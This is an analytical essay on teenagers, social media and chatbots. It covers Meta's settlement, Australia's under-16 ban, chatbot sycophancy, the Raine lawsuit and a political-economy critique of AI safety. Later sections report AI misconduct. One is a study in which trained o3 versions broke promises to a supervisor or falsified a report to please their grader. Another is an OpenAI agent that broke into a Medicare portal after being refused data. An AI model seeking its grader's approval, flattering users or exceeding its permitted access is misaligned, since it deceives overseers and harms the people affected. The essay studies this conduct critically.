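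If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has an obvious interest in not losing its teenage users to TikTok after two hours, but the argument is sound, because a limit on two apps may move the scrolling to another.

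These terms resemble the seatbelt-like requirements that Angel and boyd would allow. They specify things Meta's engineers can do and an auditor can check, and they don't hold Meta responsible for a girl's depression. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. Her claim goes too far, because a company can agree to things a government couldn't impose. AEI reports criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if a statute required them.

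The settlement also shows that a list can leave things out. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, which lets a feed continue without end. A general duty might have covered that feature.

Another critic, the lawyer Meetali Jain, thinks the terms rely too much on parents. boyd's fieldwork gives a reason to share this concern. Amy, the Seattle teenager, was rarely allowed out. If her mother also refused to lift the daily limit, Amy might lose touch with her friends after two hours, while a girl who could meet her friends in person would hardly notice. The limit would then most affect teenagers who already have the least freedom.

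Nobody has measured what the settlement does for teenagers. The court entered it on 26 August, according to PPC Land, and Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the teenage protections, which puts the deadlines between late December 2026 and late February 2027. A new foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing online, Scientific American reports, but the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, which would leave outside researchers with little to work from. Meta could introduce each change to randomly chosen teenagers a few weeks before the rest, so that researchers could learn whether hiding likes, for instance, has any effect that a night block doesn't.

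### Australia's age limit after a year

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and many of them had several accounts, so this count doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms.

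Surveys suggest that few did. *Early days, early insights*, the first evaluation by the online safety regulator eSafety, compares answers from just before the law took effect with answers from March and April 2026. The sample was 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, according to Internet Retailing.

| Children under 16 | Before the law | About three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
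| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents in the *British Medical Journal* found much the same. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and didn't change among the youngest.

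Australia's under-16 social media ban doesn't seem to have become more effective with time. In July 2026, researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the surveys were more than two years apart, so the comparison could miss a modest change.

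boyd could take these results as support. Children and their friends found ways round a technical barrier, much as parents had in 2011. The law may also have had a side effect of the kind she warns about. eSafety found that parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 had become less aware of their children's social media use. If a girl is using a cousin's account in secret, she may find it harder to tell her mother about a message that frightened her.

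Supporters of the limit can answer that platforms haven't yet enforced it. eSafety says children kept their accounts mainly because platforms failed to introduce effective age checks, and it is investigating five platforms. To win a penalty, it must prove that a company didn't take reasonable steps, and eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* says it isn't enough to show that some children still have accounts. The government compares the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Teenagers get round the drinking age too, and few people want to abolish it. But platforms can't see their users as a shopkeeper can, so they have to guess a child's age from a photograph or from online behaviour.

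The share of children who felt left out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, which is the most encouraging result for supporters. A rule for everyone is meant to relieve that feeling, and it apparently did so somewhat, even though most of the children's friends were still online.

None of this shows whether keeping children off social media would improve their mental health, because the law hardly kept them off it. Suppose that losing an account raises a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations. Account holding fell by 10.3 percentage points, so the average gain among all children would be

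0.103 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02

standard deviations. To detect this reliably in a simple comparison, researchers would need about 37,000 children in each group. eSafety's full study follows just over 4,000 children and their families for two years. It can measure the same child repeatedly, which helps, but if it finds no effect on wellbeing, critics shouldn't conclude that social media is harmless. Comparing the children who actually lost their accounts with those who kept them would give a larger difference, but the two groups may also differ in how hard they tried to stay.

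### Britain's planned limit

Several countries, including Britain, France, Spain and Norway, have moved towards a similar limit, according to Xinhua. Britain has no results to measure yet. The British government could learn more than Australia has by requiring tested age checks from the start and surveying a large group of children well before the limit begins.

A British age limit would add to the Online Safety Act's design duties, and children would need both. Molly Russell was 14 when she died, so a limit of 16 would have covered her if the platforms had enforced it. But it would not protect a depressed girl who had just turned 16, because she could open an account and receive the same posts as Molly unless the company had changed its feed.

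## Chatbots and teenagers

Molly Russell's feed showed her posts that other people had written, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies to what a teenager tells it. Suppose 15-year-old Nora types that nobody at school would notice if she stopped coming. The chatbot replies that it makes sense for her to expect nothing from them. She believes it a little more than before, and over the next few weeks she keeps going back to the chatbot and tells nobody else how she feels.

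An engineer would want to know why the model agreed with Nora. boyd's work on teenagers suggests also asking why she had only a chatbot to tell.

### How a model learns to agree

Engineers call the model's behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking human approval, often through flattering or agreeable replies, instead of giving better answers.

Sycophancy can arise from ordinary training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Engineers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of ideal replies. Then they have it reply to prompts and score each reply with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Since people can't rate millions of replies, companies usually train a second model to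 predict their ratings.

If people tend to rate agreement highly, a reward based on their ratings will favor it too. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both people and the models that predict their ratings sometimes rated a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a correct one.

Suppose the model can either agree with Nora or ask who at school has been kind to her and whether she could talk to someone tonight. Experts would score the agreeing reply 0.5 and the question 0.8. Users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, would score them 0.9 and 0.5. The total reward is the experts' score plus the users' score multiplied by a weight. In a common form of training, the odds that the model agrees then become

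old odds × e^(reward for agreeing − reward for asking)/β

where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the weight on users' clicks has a large effect:

| Weight on users' clicks | Reward for agreeing | Reward for asking | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 27% |
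| 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 73% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest preference among users can turn into a strong habit in the model.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, as well as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company began to withdraw it three days later.

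The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company didn't report removing the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's decisions mattered as well as its reward formula. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". An engineer can describe the failure as a badly weighted reward, and a sociologist as a company trusting its users' approval over its own staff's doubts. Both descriptions are accurate, and each suggests a fix that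 the other might miss.

OpenAI promised both kinds of repair. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's personality block a launch. It also promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than clicks, but Nora could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that gives her reasons to avoid her classmates.

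### Testing the replies

In 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with health emergencies, such as suicidal thoughts, in conversations with 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in 83% of their conversations. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, did so in 22% of theirs.

That October, OpenAI reported results from a test it had designed using deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its new model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

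OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested the product's safeguards and found that most failed, according to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*. The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend, and it didn't alert parents when users discussed self-harm and suicide. Klein (2026), in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, describes the second failure as not telling parents promptly. Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use the product for now.

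These tests used different models and standards, so they can't be combined to show a trend. OpenAI's figures suggest its replies improved in 2025, and the later test suggests the protections around the replies still worked badly a year later. None of the three measured sycophancy separately. A chatbot could give Nora a crisis line number and still agree that nobody at school cares about her.

### What young people type

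Teenagers mostly use chatbots for things other than emotional support. In a Pew survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 54% had used one for schoolwork and 12% had got emotional support from one (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). In a *JAMA Pediatrics* survey with a slightly different question, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*). Of those, 63.3% had told no one.

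*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, by the psychologist Anne Maheux and her team, examines what young people typed into chatbots rather than relying on surveys, which depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. The team used records from 3,363 American children and teenagers whose parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with a keyboard that records keystrokes. The records run from January to September 2025 and cover 88 chatbot apps. The researchers grouped everything one person typed into one app on one day, which gave them 42,355 "app-days". A language model sorted these by theme, and the team checked its results against 360 records that people had coded.

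| What they typed | Share of users who did so at least once | Share of app-days |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot as a tool, for example for homework | 83% | 62% |
| Chatted as if with a friend | 25% | 6% |
| Described violence, often in role-play | 21% | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% |
| Practised or planned a real conversation | 15% | 3% |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% |
| Sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% |
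| Sought support for anger or frustration | 8% | 1% |

Young people seem to seek emotional support from chatbots on few days, but a fairly large share do so at some point. A company that tracked only how much of its traffic involved emotional support could easily overlook Nora. Most of the 417 young people who sought support for sadness or anxiety used ChatGPT for it at least once, so rules that cover only companion apps would miss many of them. Maheux's team also suggests that some young people may cope with distress through role-play without ever asking for help. If so, a safeguard triggered only by requests for help would miss them.

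The keyboard didn't record the chatbots' replies, so the study can't show how often they agreed with a despairing message. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura. Every child in the sample had a parent who was willing to pay for monitoring, and the team thinks risky use may be more common among other children. Such parents are probably more involved than most, so the sample may also leave out many of the teenagers who matter most to the sociological account.

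### Who else could they tell?

If Nora turned to a chatbot because she had no trusted adult or therapist, a better chatbot would not solve her main problem. boyd makes much the same argument about social media, partly because of what she saw at Crisis Text Line. The best evidence that the argument applies to chatbots comes from a Rithm Project survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24.

In that survey, 18% relied on AI for emotional support. Freeland Fisher describes two quite different groups among them in *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data*. Most "social processors" said they always had someone to turn to in person, compared with only 7% of "private processors", who were also more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more. Someone who saw only their chats might not be able to tell the two groups apart.

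Freeland Fisher, who works on measuring young people's relationships, draws on boyd's idea that technology "mirrors and magnifies" everyday life. She concludes that adults may do more good by attending to children's offline lives than by focusing on digital tools alone. The survey is good evidence that isolated young people use chatbots differently, but it can't show that isolation causes the urge to use them more. The urge might instead lead to isolation, if someone who gets instant sympathy from a chatbot stops calling her friends. The mirror metaphor also fits chatbots less well than it fitted MySpace. A profile page displayed what a teenager and her friends had written, whereas a chatbot adds its own sentences, which a company has trained it to write in a certain way.

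Young people with nobody to talk to don't always turn to a chatbot. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* points out that the young people in the Rithm survey who didn't use AI had the lowest socioeconomic status of any group. The survey concluded that young people from low-income households use AI less and are more socially vulnerable. A school counsellor might help those who don't use AI a lot, whereas making chatbots less sycophantic would not help them.

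Project Vibes, a research team led by Michele Ybarra, has been collecting data on what teenagers think of AI. boyd presented some of it in June 2026, in a lecture for the 25th anniversary of the Oxford Internet Institute. In her post about the lecture, she calls the data "a doozy" but gives no results.

Other surveys suggest that young people have mixed feelings about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that only 22% of Gen Z, which includes people in their twenties, told Gallup they were excited about AI, and the share who felt angry about it had risen nine points to 31%. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people in February and March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). But in Pew's survey a few months earlier, more teenagers expected AI to be good for them than bad. As with social media, teenagers may resent AI and still use it.

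### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a teenager in Orange County, California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August that year for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say OpenAI had technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

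In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and pointed to risk factors that it said came before his use of ChatGPT. This argument resembles a sociological account, but a defendant is using it to avoid blame. Even if OpenAI is right about the earlier troubles, it could still be liable for any harm that its design added, as in the 1968 General Motors lawsuit.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine suit with 12 others so that one court could handle their shared questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side.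 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still fighting the cases on 1 December.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users and make them dependent. The April 2025 episode supports a weaker charge. OpenAI rewarded approval and failed to check what else it was encouraging, which could be negligent without being a plan to create dependence.

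### Separating the two causes

If sycophancy causes most of the harm, an agreeable model should harm even well-supported teenagers, and retraining the model should help them soon afterwards. If the main cause is a lack of help, isolated teenagers should do badly whichever model they use, and those who get a counsellor should improve even if they keep using the chatbot.

Both could be largely true. Suppose these are the numbers who get seriously worse among 10,000 distressed teenagers in each situation:

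| | Careful model | Agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Has an adult to turn to | 100 | 150 |
| Has nobody to turn to | 200 | 500 |

With neither protection, 500 get worse, 400 more than with both. Fixing the model alone would prevent 300 of those 400 cases, or 75%. Finding each teenager an adult would prevent 350, or 88%. The shares add up to more than 100% because in many cases either repair would have been enough. An engineer and a social worker could each truthfully say that their remedy would prevent most of the harm, but that wouldn't mean the other's remedy hardly matters.

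Each remedy also depends on the other. A retrained model would probably advise Nora to talk to an adult she trusts, which is useless if she has none. An alert to her parents could bring help quickly, or it could put her in danger if a parent is the reason for her despair. A model that refused to discuss sadness would never agree with a hopeless thought, but some teenagers would lose the only place where they express one. Similarly, a new school counsellor can't help a girl who tells nobody, and the counsellor isn't available at midnight.

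OpenAI already has data that could test the technical account. Its sycophantic update reached users within two days and was withdrawn a few days later, and this timing had nothing to do with how any individual teenager felt. The company could compare the same users' conversations before, during and after the update to see whether people who began with a hopeless message sounded more hopeless by the end while it was in use. A few days would be too short to show any effect on depression, but long enough to show whether the chatbot's agreement worsened a user's mood over an evening.

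Testing both causes together would take an experiment. Because clinics with waiting lists can't see everyone at once, they could fairly use a lottery to decide which teenagers get early appointments. Researchers could also randomly give half of each group a chatbot that disagrees more readily, provided that both versions had passed the same safety tests and a clinician could step in. After two months, the researchers would compare hopelessness across the four groups and ask each teenager whether they had told anyone else how they felt.

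## AI companies, political economy and the argument about safety

An experiment like this could help a company make its chatbot safer for teenagers such as Nora, but it would not show who decides what the company builds, who pays for it or who could stop it. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) consider those questions more urgent. They call chatbot-assisted suicide and biased algorithms "reprehensible harms", but argue that critics who concentrate on such harms can end up helping the industry. In the traps article, boyd and Janet Vertesi had already criticised narrow research on fairness. With Alex Taylor and Benjamin Shestakofsky, they extend that criticism to much of the public debate about AI.

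### The Project of AI

Political economy is the study of how politics, markets and society shape one another. Vertesi and colleagues use it to describe what they call the Project of AI, the network of companies, investors, infrastructure and governments that builds and profits from AI. In the case of a chatbot, the Project includes, along with the chatbot itself, the cloud company that owns part of the chatbot's maker and rents it computers, the fund that paid for the data centre, and the officials who approved the data centre's electricity supply.

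Part of the theory comes from Manuel Castells, a sociologist who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. Castells used the term "network-making power" for the ability to decide whom a network connects and what purpose it serves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of the capital, software tools and computing power that a new AI company needs, so a rival with a better model may still add to their profits.

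Another part comes from the sociologist Neil Fligstein, who studies how markets form. In a new market, nobody knows which firms will last or what the rules will be. The best-connected firms try to establish an order that suits them. They form alliances, ask governments for subsidies and support rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. They can compete hard with one another and still share an interest in keeping that order.

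On this account, technology companies and their investors had plenty of money by 2022 but had failed to make a success of cryptocurrency or the metaverse, and ChatGPT gave them a new opportunity. This helps explain why so much money moved into AI so quickly. It explains less well why the public took up ChatGPT and not the metaverse, since rich investors had backed both. Explaining that difference requires looking at what the technology could do.

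### Four debates as decoys

In this argument, a decoy is a debate about AI that draws attention away from who gains power and money. Companies create some decoys deliberately, and well-meaning critics create others. Vertesi and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that people who join these debates help to build the Project by making AI seem more important. That claim needs separate evidence, because a debate can distract people without making anyone richer.

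The ontological decoy is the debate about what AI is. Bender (2026), for example, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. Vertesi and colleagues think nobody can settle the question, because companies benefit from keeping the term vague. From 2023, entrepreneurs, academics and charities seeking funding had to present their work as contributing to AI or criticising it. The team would study where that money goes and who directs it. But definitions can also restrain companies. A law on AI has to say which software it covers, and a company can exploit a vague definition.

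The inevitability decoy is the debate about when some predicted form of AI will arrive and how everyone should prepare. If its arrival is certain, a risky investment looks necessary. Vertesi and colleagues point out that executives who compare AI to the Manhattan Project leave out the nuclear scientists' guilt and their later work against nuclear proliferation. Even a workshop where residents help design an AI system can reinforce the idea that the system is coming anyway. The team would look at what people use the predictions to justify, such as data centres and subsidies, and at who could still refuse. A town can refuse a data centre much more easily than one country can prevent a model that several others want to build.

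The disruption decoy is the debate about how many jobs AI will take. Vertesi and colleagues believe it draws attention away from managers who cite AI while making ordinary cuts or moving work to countries with cheaper labour and less oversight. They would trace where the work goes and who profits. If a company closes a call centre "because of AI", a researcher can easily find out who now answers the calls. If people in another country do, AI was an excuse, but if software does, the debate about jobs was focused on the right issue.

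The regulatory decoy is the debate about how to regulate AI as a product. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues suggest asking what such a law would do for OpenAI. If a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.2% of its revenue, while a start-up with $30 million would pay two-thirds. The licence might still keep a dangerous model off the market, and legislators would have to weigh that against the lost competition.

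The team favours regulation that acts directly on economic power, such as stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains. It prefers the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which governs how "gatekeeper" companies deal with others, to the AI Act, which often lets firms assess the risks of their own systems.

### The safety decoy

AI safety can mean that a product works reliably, that it doesn't hurt people, or that a future superintelligence doesn't destroy humanity. Set out as premises, the argument of Vertesi and colleagues is:

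1. AI companies use whichever meaning of "safety" suits their audience.
2. When the danger under discussion is a future superintelligence, the companies building AI seem best placed to prevent it.
3. By talking about safety, they therefore gain money, authority and trust.
4. In practice, safety depends on organisations, including their resources, rules and culture.
5. Research that treats safety as a technical property of a model leaves the organisations as they are.
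6. So the debate about AI safety strengthens the companies it is supposed to restrain.

There is reasonable evidence that the meaning of "safety" shifts. Anthropic has described a "portfolio approach" to safety, which covers both everyday harms and human extinction. In early 2026 it publicly resisted taking people out of decisions about firing weapons. Altman assured the public that the US military would follow OpenAI's "safety principles" when it used the company's tools in war. Both companies may have been sincere, but a reader who hears only that they care about safety learns very little about what they mean by it.

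Anthropic's history also supports the claim that worrying about superintelligence can help the industry grow. Most of its leaders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting existential risk, and the result was another company building powerful models. But Vertesi and colleagues go too far when they write that the people in charge of managing this risk will suffer least. Company executives may suffer least from pollution or lost jobs, but they would not survive human extinction.

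The team is mostly right about organisations, but overstates the point in writing that safety "always devolves into" questions about them. A well-run company can still train a model that behaves badly for reasons nobody there understands. Technical research also sometimes changes organisations. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

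To support their conclusion, Vertesi and colleagues would need to compare what companies gain from the safety debate when it reassures customers with what they lose when it persuades legislators to restrict them. They don't make that comparison. They also complain that companies release tools without effective guardrails. Proving that requires testing the guardrails, which is a large part of what safety researchers do.

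### A useful debate about a real danger

Evidence that AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence doesn't show whether superintelligence is dangerous. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit when people worry about fires, and fires are still a real danger. Similarly, Meta's wish to discredit Jonathan Haidt didn't make boyd's criticism of him wrong.

Vertesi and colleagues would probably reply that a decoy doesn't have to be false. They write that they don't wish to "denigrate important work" on AI and society, but worry that researchers will think they are holding companies accountable while missing where the power lies. This is a good answer for biased algorithms, which they accept are harmful. They don't make the same concession about existential risk, which they discuss mainly through the ideologies of the people concerned about it.

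The reply is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion, where they call the political economy of AI the "most pressing, urgent issue" that AI raises. Ranking it above dangerous models requires an estimate of how dangerous the models are, and someone who dismisses that question as a decoy has no basis for the ranking.

Another objection is that the theory may be impossible to refute because it could fit any outcome. Under the theory, companies are protecting their power both when they oppose regulation and when they ask for it, and critics of AI help to build the technology. Cheap or open models might disrupt the leading companies or be absorbed by them, and the theory could fit either result.

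Vertesi and colleagues don't count all criticism as support, so their theory can be tested. Antitrust cases and the Digital Markets Act target the network itself, so they should weaken it, while product rules should leave it intact or strengthen it. A researcher could compare the leading firms' share of revenue and computing power before and after each kind of law, using countries without the law as controls. If a safety law reduced that share as much as an antitrust law did, that would be evidence against the theory.

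Treating the safety debate as a decoy also carries a practical risk. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* says the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the subject to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who thinks the left will come to see this as a mistake. Vertesi and colleagues might discount his view because he works for OpenAI. But if critics of corporate power leave the debate, the companies will face fewer opponents in it.

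### A failure that arises in training

Sycophancy is one bad habit a model can learn in training, and reward-seeking is another. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to spot because the two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

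Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a model's pursuit of what its grader rewards from its pursuit of what its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each side wanted but never showed a model acting on it.

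Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high with the documents about finishing as with the documents about honesty. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. The gap also widened on a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

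Højmark and colleagues tested whether training had simply made o3 more responsive to anything it read about authority. They set different authorities against each other over trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

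This is hard to explain through political economy alone. The early and late versions of the model came from the same company, with the same investors and allies, and differed in how much training they had received. A publicly owned laboratory that used the same grader for as long would probably have produced a similar model.

Vertesi and colleagues write that the interests of the people driving AI shape its technical features, which applies here because someone at OpenAI chose the grader and decided to keep training. Højmark and colleagues themselves expect reward-seeking to grow partly because companies are rapidly expanding this kind of training. Commercial interests may explain why a company trains a model for so long, but a legislator who broke up the company would still need to know what that training does to the model, which the experiment helps to explain.

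The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which fits the claim that companies pay for safety research. In this case the company helped publish what the team calls "a clear alignment failure" in its own model.

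### The Medicare breach

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps without waiting for instructions. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

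The breach itself needs a technical explanation. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the portal had a flaw that let an outsider give its server instructions without a password. Explaining why the agent exploited the flaw instead of reporting that the data were unavailable requires looking at its training. Reward-seeking is one possible cause, but nobody has shown that it was responsible. OpenAI could give the same task to earlier and later versions of the model in a sealed copy of the portal and see whether the later versions break in more often.

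The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different kind of explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Vertesi and colleagues cite in their argument about safety. Perrow had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where small failures combined to cause a disaster. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

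Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, there is time to find another. By "normal", Perrow meant that the accident comes from the way the system is built, not that it happens often. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

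The theory fits some of the breach. The agent could go from one government website to another faster than a person could follow, and OpenAI's later review covered "billions" of runs. Even if the chance of a break-in were only one in 500 million per run, a company that carried out 2 billion runs could expect four break-ins and would have about a 98% chance of at least one.

But someone could have foreseen the danger of an agent with fewer safeguards and access to live websites. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, made a similar objection about Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that operators needed new instructions, but the company didn't send them in time. On this view, the main failure was that people who knew about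 a danger did not tell the people who needed to know.

### Ninety-two days

The same thing happened after the Medicare breach.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | At least 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office had not heard | 9 |

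OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It then emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

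Better monitoring would have shortened only the first period. If software had flagged the break-in within a day and nothing else had changed, the prime minister's office would still have waited 39 days. To explain the other delays, a researcher would have to ask who at OpenAI could decide to notify a foreign government, whether they had a deadline and what they feared would happen if they wrote too soon. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. Normal accident theory is of little use here, because people had a month to act and events were not moving too fast for them.

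Vertesi and colleagues would also look at the company's relationships with the government. Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that AI companies also see Australia as a good place for data centres. OpenAI therefore had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox, and a reason to avoid embarrassment, but this doesn't show that it delayed for that reason or that Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles.

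The company's apology is a better illustration of the regulatory decoy. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. Its engineers know things that officials need to learn, but a company that helps write disclosure rules may prefer flexible ones. Australia's government, which plans AI safety legislation for 2027, could set a fixed deadline for disclosure, such as 72 hours after a company first records a breach. An inspector could enforce the deadline by comparing the date the breach was recorded with the date it was disclosed.

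### The traps in safety research

Technical and social explanations don't have to compete for attention in this way. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, apply the five abstraction traps to AI safety research without dismissing it. They compare three fields that each formed around a different fear. Safety researchers worry about extinction, fairness researchers worry about inequality, and researchers who design robots and vehicles to work with people worry about accidents.

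Earlier AI researchers asked how well a system pursues its objective. Andrus and colleagues credit safety researchers with broadening this to ask whether the objective is the right one, but they think the field considers ripple effects "in a narrowly formal manner". In their example, researchers add the effects of self-driving cars on traffic and roads to their models as further variables, but seldom question whether such cars should become the main form of transport.

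Some of this is out of date. In 2021 the field was small, and Andrus and colleagues could complain about thought experiments with robots that turn everything into paperclips. Højmark and colleagues have since tested a real model from a commercial training run. They also avoid the portability trap, because they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The framing trap is harder for them to escape, because their experiment includes the model, the grader and a few imagined authorities, but not the managers who would decide what to do if a model scored badly. Those managers could have an accurate measure of reward-seeking and still release the model.

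As a remedy, Andrus and colleagues propose training graduate students in something like a legal or medical clinic, where they would work with clients long-term under a professor's supervision. A student who had spent six months at Services Australia might have known that nobody watched the inbox at night. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it wouldn't help much if a manager ignored what the student had learned.

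### Fast progress and slow institutions

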